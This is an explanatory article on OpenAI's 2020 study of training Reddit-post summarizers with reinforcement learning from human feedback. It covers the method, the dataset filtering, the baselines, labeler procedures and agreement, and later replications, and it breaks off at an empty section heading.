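# Learning to summarize Reddit posts from human comparisons: OpenAI's 2020 study

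## What the study set out to do and the ideas it uses

In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that language models write better summaries when they learn from people's choices between summaries than when they only imitate human-written ones. The team worked mainly with posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short version marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to a long post. They paid people to pick the better of two summaries of the same post, trained a model to predict those picks, and then adjusted a second model to write summaries that the first scored highly. This technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and most people first heard of it in 2022, with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,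 counts the summarization work among the technique's early breakthroughs.

The usual way to build a summarizer in 2020 was to collect many documents with human-written summaries and train a model to reproduce the summaries. A model trained this way learns to imitate the poor summaries as well as the good ones. Because of how language models learn, the training also penalizes an invented fact no more than a harmless choice of synonym.

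### What imitation teaches a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: from the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of the individual steps:

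$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If a three-token text has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its natural log probability is about −4.6. The closer the log probability is to zero, the higher the probability the model gives the text.

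Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for one task. For summarization, this dataset pairs each document with a human-written summary, called the reference summary, and training raises the log probability of that summary given the document. The study calls the result a supervised model.

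Suppose a reference summary contains the words "going to the beach", and the model gives "beach" a probability of 0.6 at that point. The training loss for that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, because it depends only on the probability of the reference's own word. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on "seaside", which would do no harm, or on "mountains", which would be false.

In one real post from the dataset, a man of twenty asks for tips on his first ever date, a trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier. He says he had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on actual dates. Supervised training uses his own summary of the post as the correct answer, even though it leaves out the girl and begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could easily take to mean that he is newly single.

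Another weakness, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is that the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use. An early mistake can therefore lead it into kinds of text it never trained on. Better ways of choosing tokens help somewhat. Beam search, for example, tracks several candidate continuations and favors the most likely, but it can produce repetitive text.

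### Why an alignment team chose summaries

In all these cases the training objective differs from what people want from the model. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry about the same gap in systems where far more is at stake. Stiennon and colleagues describe the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, which Paul Christiano led. The nine authors were Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei and Christiano. They posted the paper on 2 September 2020, and it appeared at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

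The team reasoned that when a summarizer makes up a fact, it does little harm, and anyone can catch the error by reading the original. As AI systems grow more capable and take on more important tasks, their mistakes will probably become harder to spot and more dangerous, so it makes sense to practice on a task where mistakes are still minor and visible. Summarization also suits a test of human feedback because nobody has a formula for a good summary, and the team thought it hard to measure quality without asking people. In its own account of the project, OpenAI added the short-term aim of finding out whether human feedback could improve a model's performance on a useful task at all.

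### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning offers an alternative to imitation. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a reward is a number that scores the result. For summaries, the situation is the post plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, so a language model already is a policy. Training changes the policy π so as to raise the average reward r over posts x and the summaries y that the policy writes for them:

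$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The hard part is finding a reward worth raising. Stiennon and colleagues learned theirs from human comparisons, which gave them what researchers call a reward model. Such a model has seen only a limited range of summaries, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in that range. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy moved away from the supervised model it started from. They measured the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

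$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P stands for the optimized policy and Q for the supervised model. Suppose a post has only two possible summaries. The supervised model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after optimization the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51 instead, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence grows quickly when the policy concentrates on summaries that were unlikely under the supervised model. If the policy always writes one summary to which the supervised model gave a probability of one in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

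### Two attempts from 2019

Before anyone learned a reward for summaries from people, researchers mostly used an automatic score called ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the units that a machine-written summary shares with one or more human-written ones. These units can be single words, runs of consecutive words, longer word sequences or pairs of words.

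In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested whether ROUGE can be used to distinguish good summaries of an article from bad ones. They used 500 articles from CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail news stories, with five summaries per article and existing ratings of each summary by five crowd workers. The rank correlation between the single-word version of ROUGE and the human ratings was only 0.29. About 39% of the summaries rated good by ROUGE were also good by the human ratings.

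The group then trained a reward model on the same 2,500 rated summaries. It needed only the article and the summary, not a reference summary, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human scores on summaries held out from training. Training it to pick the better of two summaries generally worked better than training it to predict the ratings, and the OpenAI team later used the same pairwise approach for its reward model. Böhm and colleagues then used the learned reward to train a summarizer and compared it with the same system trained with ROUGE as its reward. Readers rated the first system's output higher on 75% of documents and the ROUGE-trained system's higher on 15%, even though the first system had lower ROUGE scores. The percentages are rough because the test covered only twenty documents and three raters.

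Böhm and colleagues tried their reward on an extractive and an abstractive system. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one rewords the content, which leaves more room for error. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather turned up late for a workout, but the abstractive system wrote that Mayweather had made the promise. The distinction is important for the other precursor, which came from OpenAI.

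Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had already tried most of the 2020 study's method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and six of the eight authors worked on both papers. They started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and collected 60,000 judgments for each of their main summarization models. In each judgment, a paid worker, called a labeler, chose the best of four summaries. The labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

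The authors were right to find those numbers worrying. The model had become what they called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The labelers slightly preferred an even cruder method, which used the first three sentences of the text as the summary.

Labelers preferred copied sentences partly because their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and said nothing against copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked thirty Reddit summaries from each system and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model. But accuracy cannot explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, the researchers said they thought the human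 summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspected that labelers in a hurry had picked whichever summary they could recognize as copied. On Reddit posts, labelers made the same choice as a researcher 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and guessing would give 25%. The optimization worked, so the model learned the labelers' bad habit of favoring copied text.

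This was hard to catch because Ziegler and colleagues collected labels online. Labelers judged fresh summaries while training ran, typically within half an hour, and the team repeatedly retrained the reward model on the results. By the time anyone spotted a careless worker, that worker's judgments might already have shaped the reward model. Collecting all the labels beforehand, using only the original model's summaries, was simpler but produced worse and often inaccurate summaries. As a compromise, the team proposed working in batches, where they would collect a large set of judgments, train on it, and then collect the next set using the improved model's summaries.

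### What changed in 2020

The 2020 study followed that plan and altered several other things at the same time.

- The team optimized models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, in the style of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The larger one was almost nine times the size of the 2019 model.
- Labelers received comparisons in large batches, and the researchers retrained on everything collected so far between one batch and the next. Each comparison now involved two summaries instead of four.
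- The researchers stayed in close contact with the labelers. They trained them, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback, and in the end labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.
- They separated the policy from the value network, a second network that estimates during training how much reward an unfinished summary will eventually earn. With shared parameters, early updates to the value estimate can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.
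- Optimization began from the supervised model. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this too, and their model then copied whole sentences from only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, but just 11 of 30 summaries were accurate and their labelers preferred the plain copier for 80% of posts.

Better labels and bigger models arrived together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement over 2019 came from each.

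The team first fine-tunes a pretrained model on Reddit posts and their TL;DRs to produce the supervised model. It then gathers summaries of each post from several sources, including the supervised model, the current policy and the poster's own TL;DR, and asks labelers which of two is better. It uses these comparisons to train the reward model, which takes a post and a summary and gives a number that is higher for the kind of summary labelers prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts a copy of the supervised model in small steps to raise that number minus the KL penalty. Summaries from the new policy can go back to the labelers for another round. In practice, the team did not follow this cycle strictly, and it kept revising both the collection and the training as labels accumulated.

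Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own more than half the time. A supervised model ten times as large did not achieve this.

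## Choosing the posts and training the supervised models

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that is as good as possible in the researchers' judgment. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. They hired labelers because they could not compare all the summaries themselves, but they still used their own judgment as the standard.

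Fixing the length and the reader removes some of the freedom that makes summaries hard to compare. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked workers to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five workers agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When each article came with three questions that the summary had to answer, the figure rose to 1.4. OpenAI's definition gives less guidance than three questions do, so people were still bound to disagree about what to include.

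The length limit is tight. Posts in the study's final dataset average 313 words and summaries 31, according to *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for the released summarizer equates 24 to 48 tokens with roughly 30 to 60 words, but this looks like a mistake, since a summary should not have more words than tokens.

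### Why Reddit and not news

Most summarization researchers at the time worked with CNN/DM, a collection of news articles. Journalists put the most important information first, so a news article is easy to summarize by copying its opening. Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DM articles, and nearly 60% of the marks fell in the first third of the article. The best models of 2019 only slightly outperformed lead-3, a baseline that uses the first three sentences as the summary.

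The OpenAI team's labelers even preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on news articles. They also rated summaries from T5, a Google model trained on CNN/DM, above the references, although T5 copied extensively from the articles. Such a dataset would make it hard to show that human feedback teaches a model to summarize. The same labelers gave simple copying methods poor ratings on Reddit posts, so the team trained on those posts and kept the news articles for a later test.

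However, the 2019 model had copied from Reddit posts too, so the new dataset could help only if the labelers were careful enough to notice when a copied opening left out the post's main point.

### From three million posts to 123,169

The team started with about 3 million Reddit posts with TL;DRs, which Michael Völske and colleagues had collected in 2017, and scraped more posts. It then filtered the posts as follows.

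1. It compared the text of the posts and removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates.
2. It extracted the TL;DRs again with more careful rules and kept only top-level posts, not comments.
3. It kept only posts from an allowed list of 29 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), which had plenty of posts and which a general reader could understand.
4. It dropped posts whose titles began with a variant of "Edit" or "Update", since readers usually need the earlier post to follow them.
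5. It used simple rules to drop posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex and suicide.
6. It dropped posts with a body longer than 512 tokens.

This left 287,790 posts, which the team used for reinforcement learning. That stage needs only posts, because the reward model scores whatever summary the policy writes. Supervised training also needs good summaries to imitate, so the team removed posts whose TL;DRs began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much profanity, or had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. This second filter kept 123,169 posts, or 43%.

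The allowed list was needed because labelers could hardly judge a summary of a post they didn't understand, but it also narrowed the dataset's subject matter. The forum r/relationships supplied 63,324 of the 116,722 training posts, or 54%. With r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps, the share rises to about 65%. Another 13% came from the general question forum r/AskReddit and 7% from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves. The cooking forum contributed 114 posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this raises doubts about how general their models are, and pointed to the later results on news as evidence that the models are not too specialized.

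The topic rules removed some of the most sensitive material, but a lot of unpleasant content remained because Reddit's users write with little moderation. The team warned that its models could produce offensive or biased summaries because they had learned to summarize offensive or biased posts.

The 512-token limit kept the inputs short enough for the fine-tuned models. The pretrained models could read 2,048 tokens, so a higher limit was possible but would have made training more expensive. Because of the limit, the dataset leaves out the longest posts, which readers would most like to have summarized.

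The team limited summary length for two reasons. It expected its optimized models to write summaries near the upper limit, and it wanted enough human summaries of similar length to separate the effect of quality from that of length. It had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. When it later scored the discarded summaries with its reward model, they averaged more than 0.5 nats lower than the ones it kept. If those scores are accurate, a labeler would prefer a typical kept summary to a typical discarded one by odds of about 1.6 to 1. The reward model also tends to give longer summaries higher scores, so some of the discarded ones may have scored lower just for being short. Still, the filter probably made the human references harder to beat, since it removed many of the weakest.

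The team held out about 5% of the posts for validation. It used 1,913 of these to choose between models during development and excluded them from the final evaluations. The public release also has a separate test file. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* lists 116,722 training posts, 6,447 validation posts and 6,553 test posts. The training and validation posts add up to 123,169, which is the paper's total, so that total seems to leave out the test file.

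According to the original paper's appendix, OpenAI used the larger dataset for reinforcement learning, so its million summaries would have taken fewer than four passes through the posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They guessed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 supervised training posts for reinforcement learning and did so themselves, which took about 8.6 passes to reach a million summaries.

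Researchers still train on the filtered posts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, uses them to test a new training method on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, limiting summaries to 50 tokens. Such experiments inherit the 2020 study's choices, including its emphasis on posts about relationship problems.

### Four model sizes and two kinds of baseline

The team used Transformer models with about 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. As in GPT-2 and GPT-3, each layer of these neural networks lets every token use information from the tokens before it. The team pretrained the models on 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. It used the 1.3B and 6.7B models for its main human-feedback experiments, and the 3B and 13B models to help measure how much size alone improves the results of supervised training.

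| Model | Layers | Numbers representing each token | Learning rate in supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3B | 32 | 2,560 | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ |

OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists the largest model at 12 billion parameters. The dimensions in the table give just under 13 billion, so the 12 and 13 billion labels seem to refer to the same model.

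The simplest baseline was a pretrained model with no further training. The researchers filled its input with posts and good summaries, then added the new post and had the model summarize it. They included as many examples as would fit in 1,999 tokens, probably three or four posts of average length. They called this a "zero-shot" baseline, though most people would now call it few-shot because the model sees examples.

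To make the supervised models, the team continued training on the filtered posts and their TL;DRs for one epoch, or one pass through the data. With 128 posts per update, this took about 912 updates. The team tried at least seven learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters. Huang and colleagues skipped this search and used a single, much lower rate for all their models. Their larger supervised models still had higher ROUGE scores than their smaller ones, as in the original study.

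Supervised training made the models copy less. On Reddit posts, between 61% and 76% of the word pairs in the prompted models' summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 48% or 49% for supervised models of every size. The supervised models later served as the starting point for both the reward models and the optimized policies.

### Preparing the input and teaching the model to stop

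The model receives each post as a single text with labels for the subreddit, title and body. The text ends with "TL;DR:", and the model continues from there. The whole text must fit in 512 tokens, but the filter applied that limit to the body alone, so some posts are too long once the title and labels are added.

In these cases the code removes whole paragraphs from the end of the post, so the input doesn't break off mid-sentence. This can remove more text than cutting at exactly 512 tokens. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a post from r/tifu goes from 519 tokens to 449 and loses the paragraph that tells how the story ended. If the poster's TL;DR mentions the ending, supervised training then teaches the model to state something missing from its input.

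GPT-style tokenizers usually treat a word and the space before it as one token. Huang and colleagues therefore put the space at the start of the summary rather than after "TL;DR:", so that the model can begin the summary with an ordinary token.

The texts in a training batch also need to have the same length, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and ignores those tokens when it computes the loss. A different token marks the end of a text. Many programmers use the end-of-text token for padding too, to avoid adding another token. Huang and colleagues advise against this because the code then ignores the real end of the summary along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop. With separate tokens, their final models always learned to end their summaries.

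They found that OpenAI's released model also ended every summary on its own within 48 tokens. The limit depends on the tokenizer, because the longest reference summaries have 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer but 53 with Pythia's. Anyone who runs the released model also has to pad the input as the team did, since OpenAI warned that the summaries would probably get worse otherwise.

### Sampling at temperature 0

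The usual way to control how a model picks its tokens is to set the temperature T, which changes the probability P of each possible next token x to

$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "beach" a probability of 0.6, "seaside" 0.3 and "mountains" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks "mountains", the false word, far less often. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word, "beach", which researchers call greedy decoding.

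Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Very low temperatures worked best, so they used temperature 0 for all models in the final human evaluations. This was fair to the supervised baselines and may have favored them. Lowering the temperature raised the baselines' ROUGE scores more than increasing model size did, and at higher temperatures the human-feedback models scored higher on ROUGE than the baselines.

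Ye and colleagues later found a similar effect on factual accuracy with the same dataset. They used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source text supports a summary. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 60 with random sampling, 84 with greedy decoding and 90 with beam search. The decoding method made much less difference for a newer Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 84, 91 and 91 respectively.

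### Were the supervised baselines strong enough?

Beating the supervised models would prove little if the team had trained them badly, and there were few published results on Reddit to compare them with. PEGASUS, a summarizer trained on posts from r/tifu, had only about 500 million parameters, and people rated its summaries below the human ones. So the OpenAI team applied its supervised training procedure to CNN/DM, where published scores were available for many other systems, and compared its 6.7B model with them.

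| Model on CNN/DM | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProphetNet | 44.20 | 21.17 | 40.69 |
| T5 | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 |
| OpenAI 6.7B supervised | 42.49 | 19.84 | 39.53 |
| Best abstractive system of mid-2019 | 42.04 | 19.77 | 39.42 |

The OpenAI model had no engineering specific to summarization, yet it scored slightly above the best abstractive system from a year earlier, though below the leaders of 2020. This is good evidence that the training procedure worked, but weaker evidence about the quality of the Reddit summaries, because the comparison used a different dataset and a score that the team considered a poor guide to quality.

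The researchers trained the supervised Reddit models with 16-bit weights and nearly all the other models with more precise 32-bit weights, which they had found to improve reinforcement learning. They say they meant to correct for this difference in the human evaluations but forgot. They estimate that using 32-bit weights would have lowered the supervised models' loss by less than a 20% increase in model size would have. The lower precision put the supervised baselines at a small disadvantage, but it can't explain why a 1.3B model beat one ten times its size.

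A more serious gap is that the team never tested supervised training on better summaries. It could have paid its labelers to spend as many hours writing careful summaries as they spent on comparisons, then trained a model to imitate those summaries. The team decided this would cost too much, so its supervised Reddit models learned only from the TL;DRs that posters wrote for their own posts.

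## Collecting comparisons from paid labelers

The team spent its labeling budget on comparisons. After having trouble with labels in 2019, the researchers put much more of their own effort into the labeling for this study. Their labelers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons.

### Writing the instructions

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same task and talked through disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. For Reddit posts, the instructions began with a description of the site and a table that translated its slang into ordinary English. They also included a sample comparison with the researchers' answer.

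Stiennon and colleagues described a good summary as a shorter text that has the essence of the original and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They asked labelers to consider six qualities, and generally to give more weight to the ones nearer the top:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
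4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

Labelers had no fixed rules for trading one quality against another and had to learn this through practice and feedback. The definition of accuracy is also loose, because a summary that leaves out half the post doesn't contain the same information, though everything in it may be true. When the team later asked labelers to rate summaries on separate scales, it used one for accuracy and another for coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

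One of the team's examples shows how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for a dress on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will break down in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both problems but also says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which isn't in her post. Summary B says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

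The researchers picked this case from ten contested ones to illustrate the conflict, so it is harder than a typical comparison. Still, if only one of the seven labelers had judged the pair, the recorded answer would have depended almost entirely on which labeler it was.

### Hiring labelers and making a comparison

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged, which removed one reason to rush. The researchers suspected that rushing had spoiled some of the labels in 2019.

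New labelers first completed paid training in which they all judged the same set of summaries. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with them, and later fired the lowest performers. This process favored people who shared the researchers' idea of a good summary, as well as people who worked carefully.

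The team built its own website for the task. Each comparison took three steps:

1. The labeler read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The team called these notes "naive interpretations".
2. The labeler then read the post.
3. The labeler marked a point on a 9-point scale, which ran from high confidence that one summary was better to high confidence that the other was.

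Labelers wrote notes on the summaries before reading the post because someone who already knows the story can fill in a summary's gaps without noticing them. In one record that Stiennon and colleagues published with the data, a driver asks how to get an investigation into a crash in which, he believes, the other car was speeding. The model's summary garbles this into "2-3m damage to my car" and doesn't make clear who was driving too fast. The labeler's note on it was "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The labeler wrote "Unclear what happened" about the poster's own summary, but still preferred it, with a score of 8. Labelers could edit their notes after reading the post, so the notes may not always show a first impression.

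Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a pool shared with other labelers. The researchers used this overlap to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed from others. They also held office hours, discussed difficult cases in video calls, and occasionally labeled comparisons themselves as a check.

### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement by which summary each person preferred, ignoring the confidence score. They left out comparisons where either person had no preference. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The ± figures below are one standard error.

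| Comparisons | Labelers with researchers | Labelers with each other | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model | 77% ± 2 | not reported | 73% ± 4 |
| Training data for the reward models | 73% ± 3 | 72% | not reported |
| Main evaluation against the posters' summaries | 73% ± 3 | 73% ± 2 | not reported |

The team used the first row for its main claim because researchers had labeled more of those comparisons than of any other kind. It suggests that a trained outsider could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. In 2019 labelers had fallen well short of that. The four-point difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that labelers were better than researchers at predicting a researcher's choice.

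Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. When both came from the same optimized policy, sampled at a high temperature, the least skilled labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other no more often than that. The easiest comparisons were between a supervised model's high-temperature sample and the poster's own summary. On these, the best labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

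After researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many disagreements must therefore have come from something that one person had missed or could be persuaded to weigh differently. But people also defer to colleagues in discussions, so the 95% doesn't prove that nearly every comparison has a right answer.

### Why the team settled for one label

When at least three labelers had judged the same training comparison, the team used the majority choice among three of them. This raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

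A simple calculation gives almost the same improvement. Suppose that each pair has a better summary and that everyone, researchers included, independently picks it with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For this to equal 0.72, p must be about 0.83. A majority of three labelers is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

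and agrees with a single researcher about 78% of the time. Even a panel that was always right would agree with that researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher makes mistakes too. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough model, but it suggests that a good part of the labelers' error was random.

Labeling one comparison three times cost about as much as labeling three comparisons once each, so the team collected one label per comparison to cover as many as possible. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of examples can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes because they partly cancel out. A bias that most labelers share, such as the 2019 labelers' liking for copied sentences, does not cancel out, and a majority vote wouldn't remove it either. The team relied on training the labelers and giving them feedback to prevent such biases.

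The researchers also tried filtering the data after collecting it. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected that person's choices to match their own 80% of the time. Labels below this level were less useful for training the reward model, but removing them still made the model less accurate. Removing the labelers with the lowest agreement didn't help either. This makes sense if even weak labelers are right more often than not, because a filter then removes more right answers than wrong ones. It also removes mostly close comparisons, from which a reward model can learn the most. The researchers did apply the confidence filter to the validation comparisons they used to choose between reward models.

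### Four rounds of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues chose which summaries to compare based on what seemed most useful at the time, without a systematic plan. They thought a simpler, more orderly procedure would probably work as well. Over the project they trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then.

The comparisons included summaries from posters, supervised models, PPO policies and a method called best-of-N, which draws N summaries from a supervised model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The totals below add up the counts that the team published for each pair of sources.

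| Generation | Reward model size | Comparisons | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3B | 10,790 | Posters' TL;DRs and a 750M supervised model |
| 2 | 6.7B | 41,914 | Supervised models of 1.3B and 6.7B; best-of-8 |
| 3 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 47,145 | Another 1.3B supervised model; the first PPO policy; best-of-8 and best-of-63 |
| 4 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 64,709 | The final supervised models; three more PPO policies; best-of-8 to best-of-512 |

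The reward models were meant to score the output of optimized policies, but most of their training data came from other sources. About 54% of the final comparisons involve only the posters' TL;DRs and summaries from two early supervised models, and only about 23% include a summary from a PPO policy. The last round of labeling partly corrected this. Nearly half of its labels compare two summaries from the same PPO policy, the kind of pair people found hardest to agree on.

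Labelers' standards could also have shifted during the long project, as people gained experience and new labelers joined. To check, the team included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and those written by the posters in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, apart from noise. This is reassuring, but the check wouldn't detect a change in taste that affected both kinds of summary equally.

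### The mismatch between the paper and the public file

The team reported 64,832 comparisons, 123 more than the sum of its detailed counts. Huang and colleagues counted 92,858 rows in the public training file, 28,026 more than the paper's total.

The breakdown by pairing shows where the extra rows are, but not why they are there. Of these rows, 5,614 compare two summaries from the final 6.7B supervised model, a pairing missing from the paper's counts. Another 15,023 are in comparisons with the two early supervised models. For instance, the file has 18,065 comparisons between posters' TL;DRs and summaries from the second of these models, while the paper lists 12,779. Nearly all the other pairings also have more comparisons in the file than in the paper.

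The file has 43% more rows than the original team reported, and the reason is undocumented. The file may keep every label from the shared pool while the paper counts each comparison once, or it may include labels that arrived after the team had trained its last reward models. Each record has a batch number and an anonymous labeler code, so someone could test both guesses. Huang and colleagues trained on the whole file in their reproduction.

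The comparisons cover only 14,767 distinct posts, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), or about six comparisons per post. Reusing a text can save money, because much of the cost of a comparison comes from paying the labeler to read the text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, labelers compared up to three pairs of summaries for each text, and the researchers accepted that the labels would be more correlated.

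Some summaries in the comparisons exceed the length limit that the team set for the reference summaries. Huang and colleagues found some as long as 169 tokens, more than three times the length of the longest reference summary. The median was 32 tokens for the preferred summaries and 30 for the rejected ones. The separate validation file has 241 different pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training file, which makes it a demanding test of whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar kinds of summary.

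### Whose preferences the data records

Twenty-one labelers, about a quarter of the total, answered an optional, anonymous survey. About 62% were women and 43% were white. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with the rest from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Two-thirds were under 40 and none were 60 or older. About 85% had a university degree. With so few answers, each person accounts for almost five percentage points in most of these figures, and the labelers who didn't answer may have been different.

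Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected labelers to match their own judgment, so the data mostly records what a small group of AI researchers considered a good summary. High agreement partly results from this selection and doesn't show that people in general would make the same choices. The survey of labelers also matters less than it would if the team had asked for their personal taste. The people who wrote the posts knew best what they had meant, but they had no say in the comparisons.

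This approach is defensible for summaries, where the researchers could state fairly clearly what they wanted. They argued that it would often be wrong for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended that the people a model will affect help define good behavior and work as labelers.

### Replacing labelers with AI models

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers soon tried having AI models make the comparisons instead. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used the filtered Reddit posts and OpenAI's comparisons to test whether an existing language model could do the labelers' job. People judged the summarizer trained on AI labels to be about as good as the one trained on human labels. This is strong evidence that an AI model can supply usable labels for this task. But human data was still the standard of comparison, and the task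 suits an AI labeler because the texts are short and the idea of a good summary is familiar.

AI labels are cheap and consistent, but a model can repeat the same mistakes, and more labels from it won't correct them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* addresses this problem. Its summarization experiments use 14,764 posts from OpenAI's comparisons, nearly all of those available.

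AI models can also check human labels. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) had three language models each judge the same 256 comparisons from the Reddit data. The researchers reversed a human label only when all three models judged it wrong, then used this small set to guide training on a larger, deliberately corrupted one. This did not consistently outperform a version of their method that used no checked labels, perhaps because 256 pairs are too few to represent the whole dataset.

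### Training on wrong or uncertain labels

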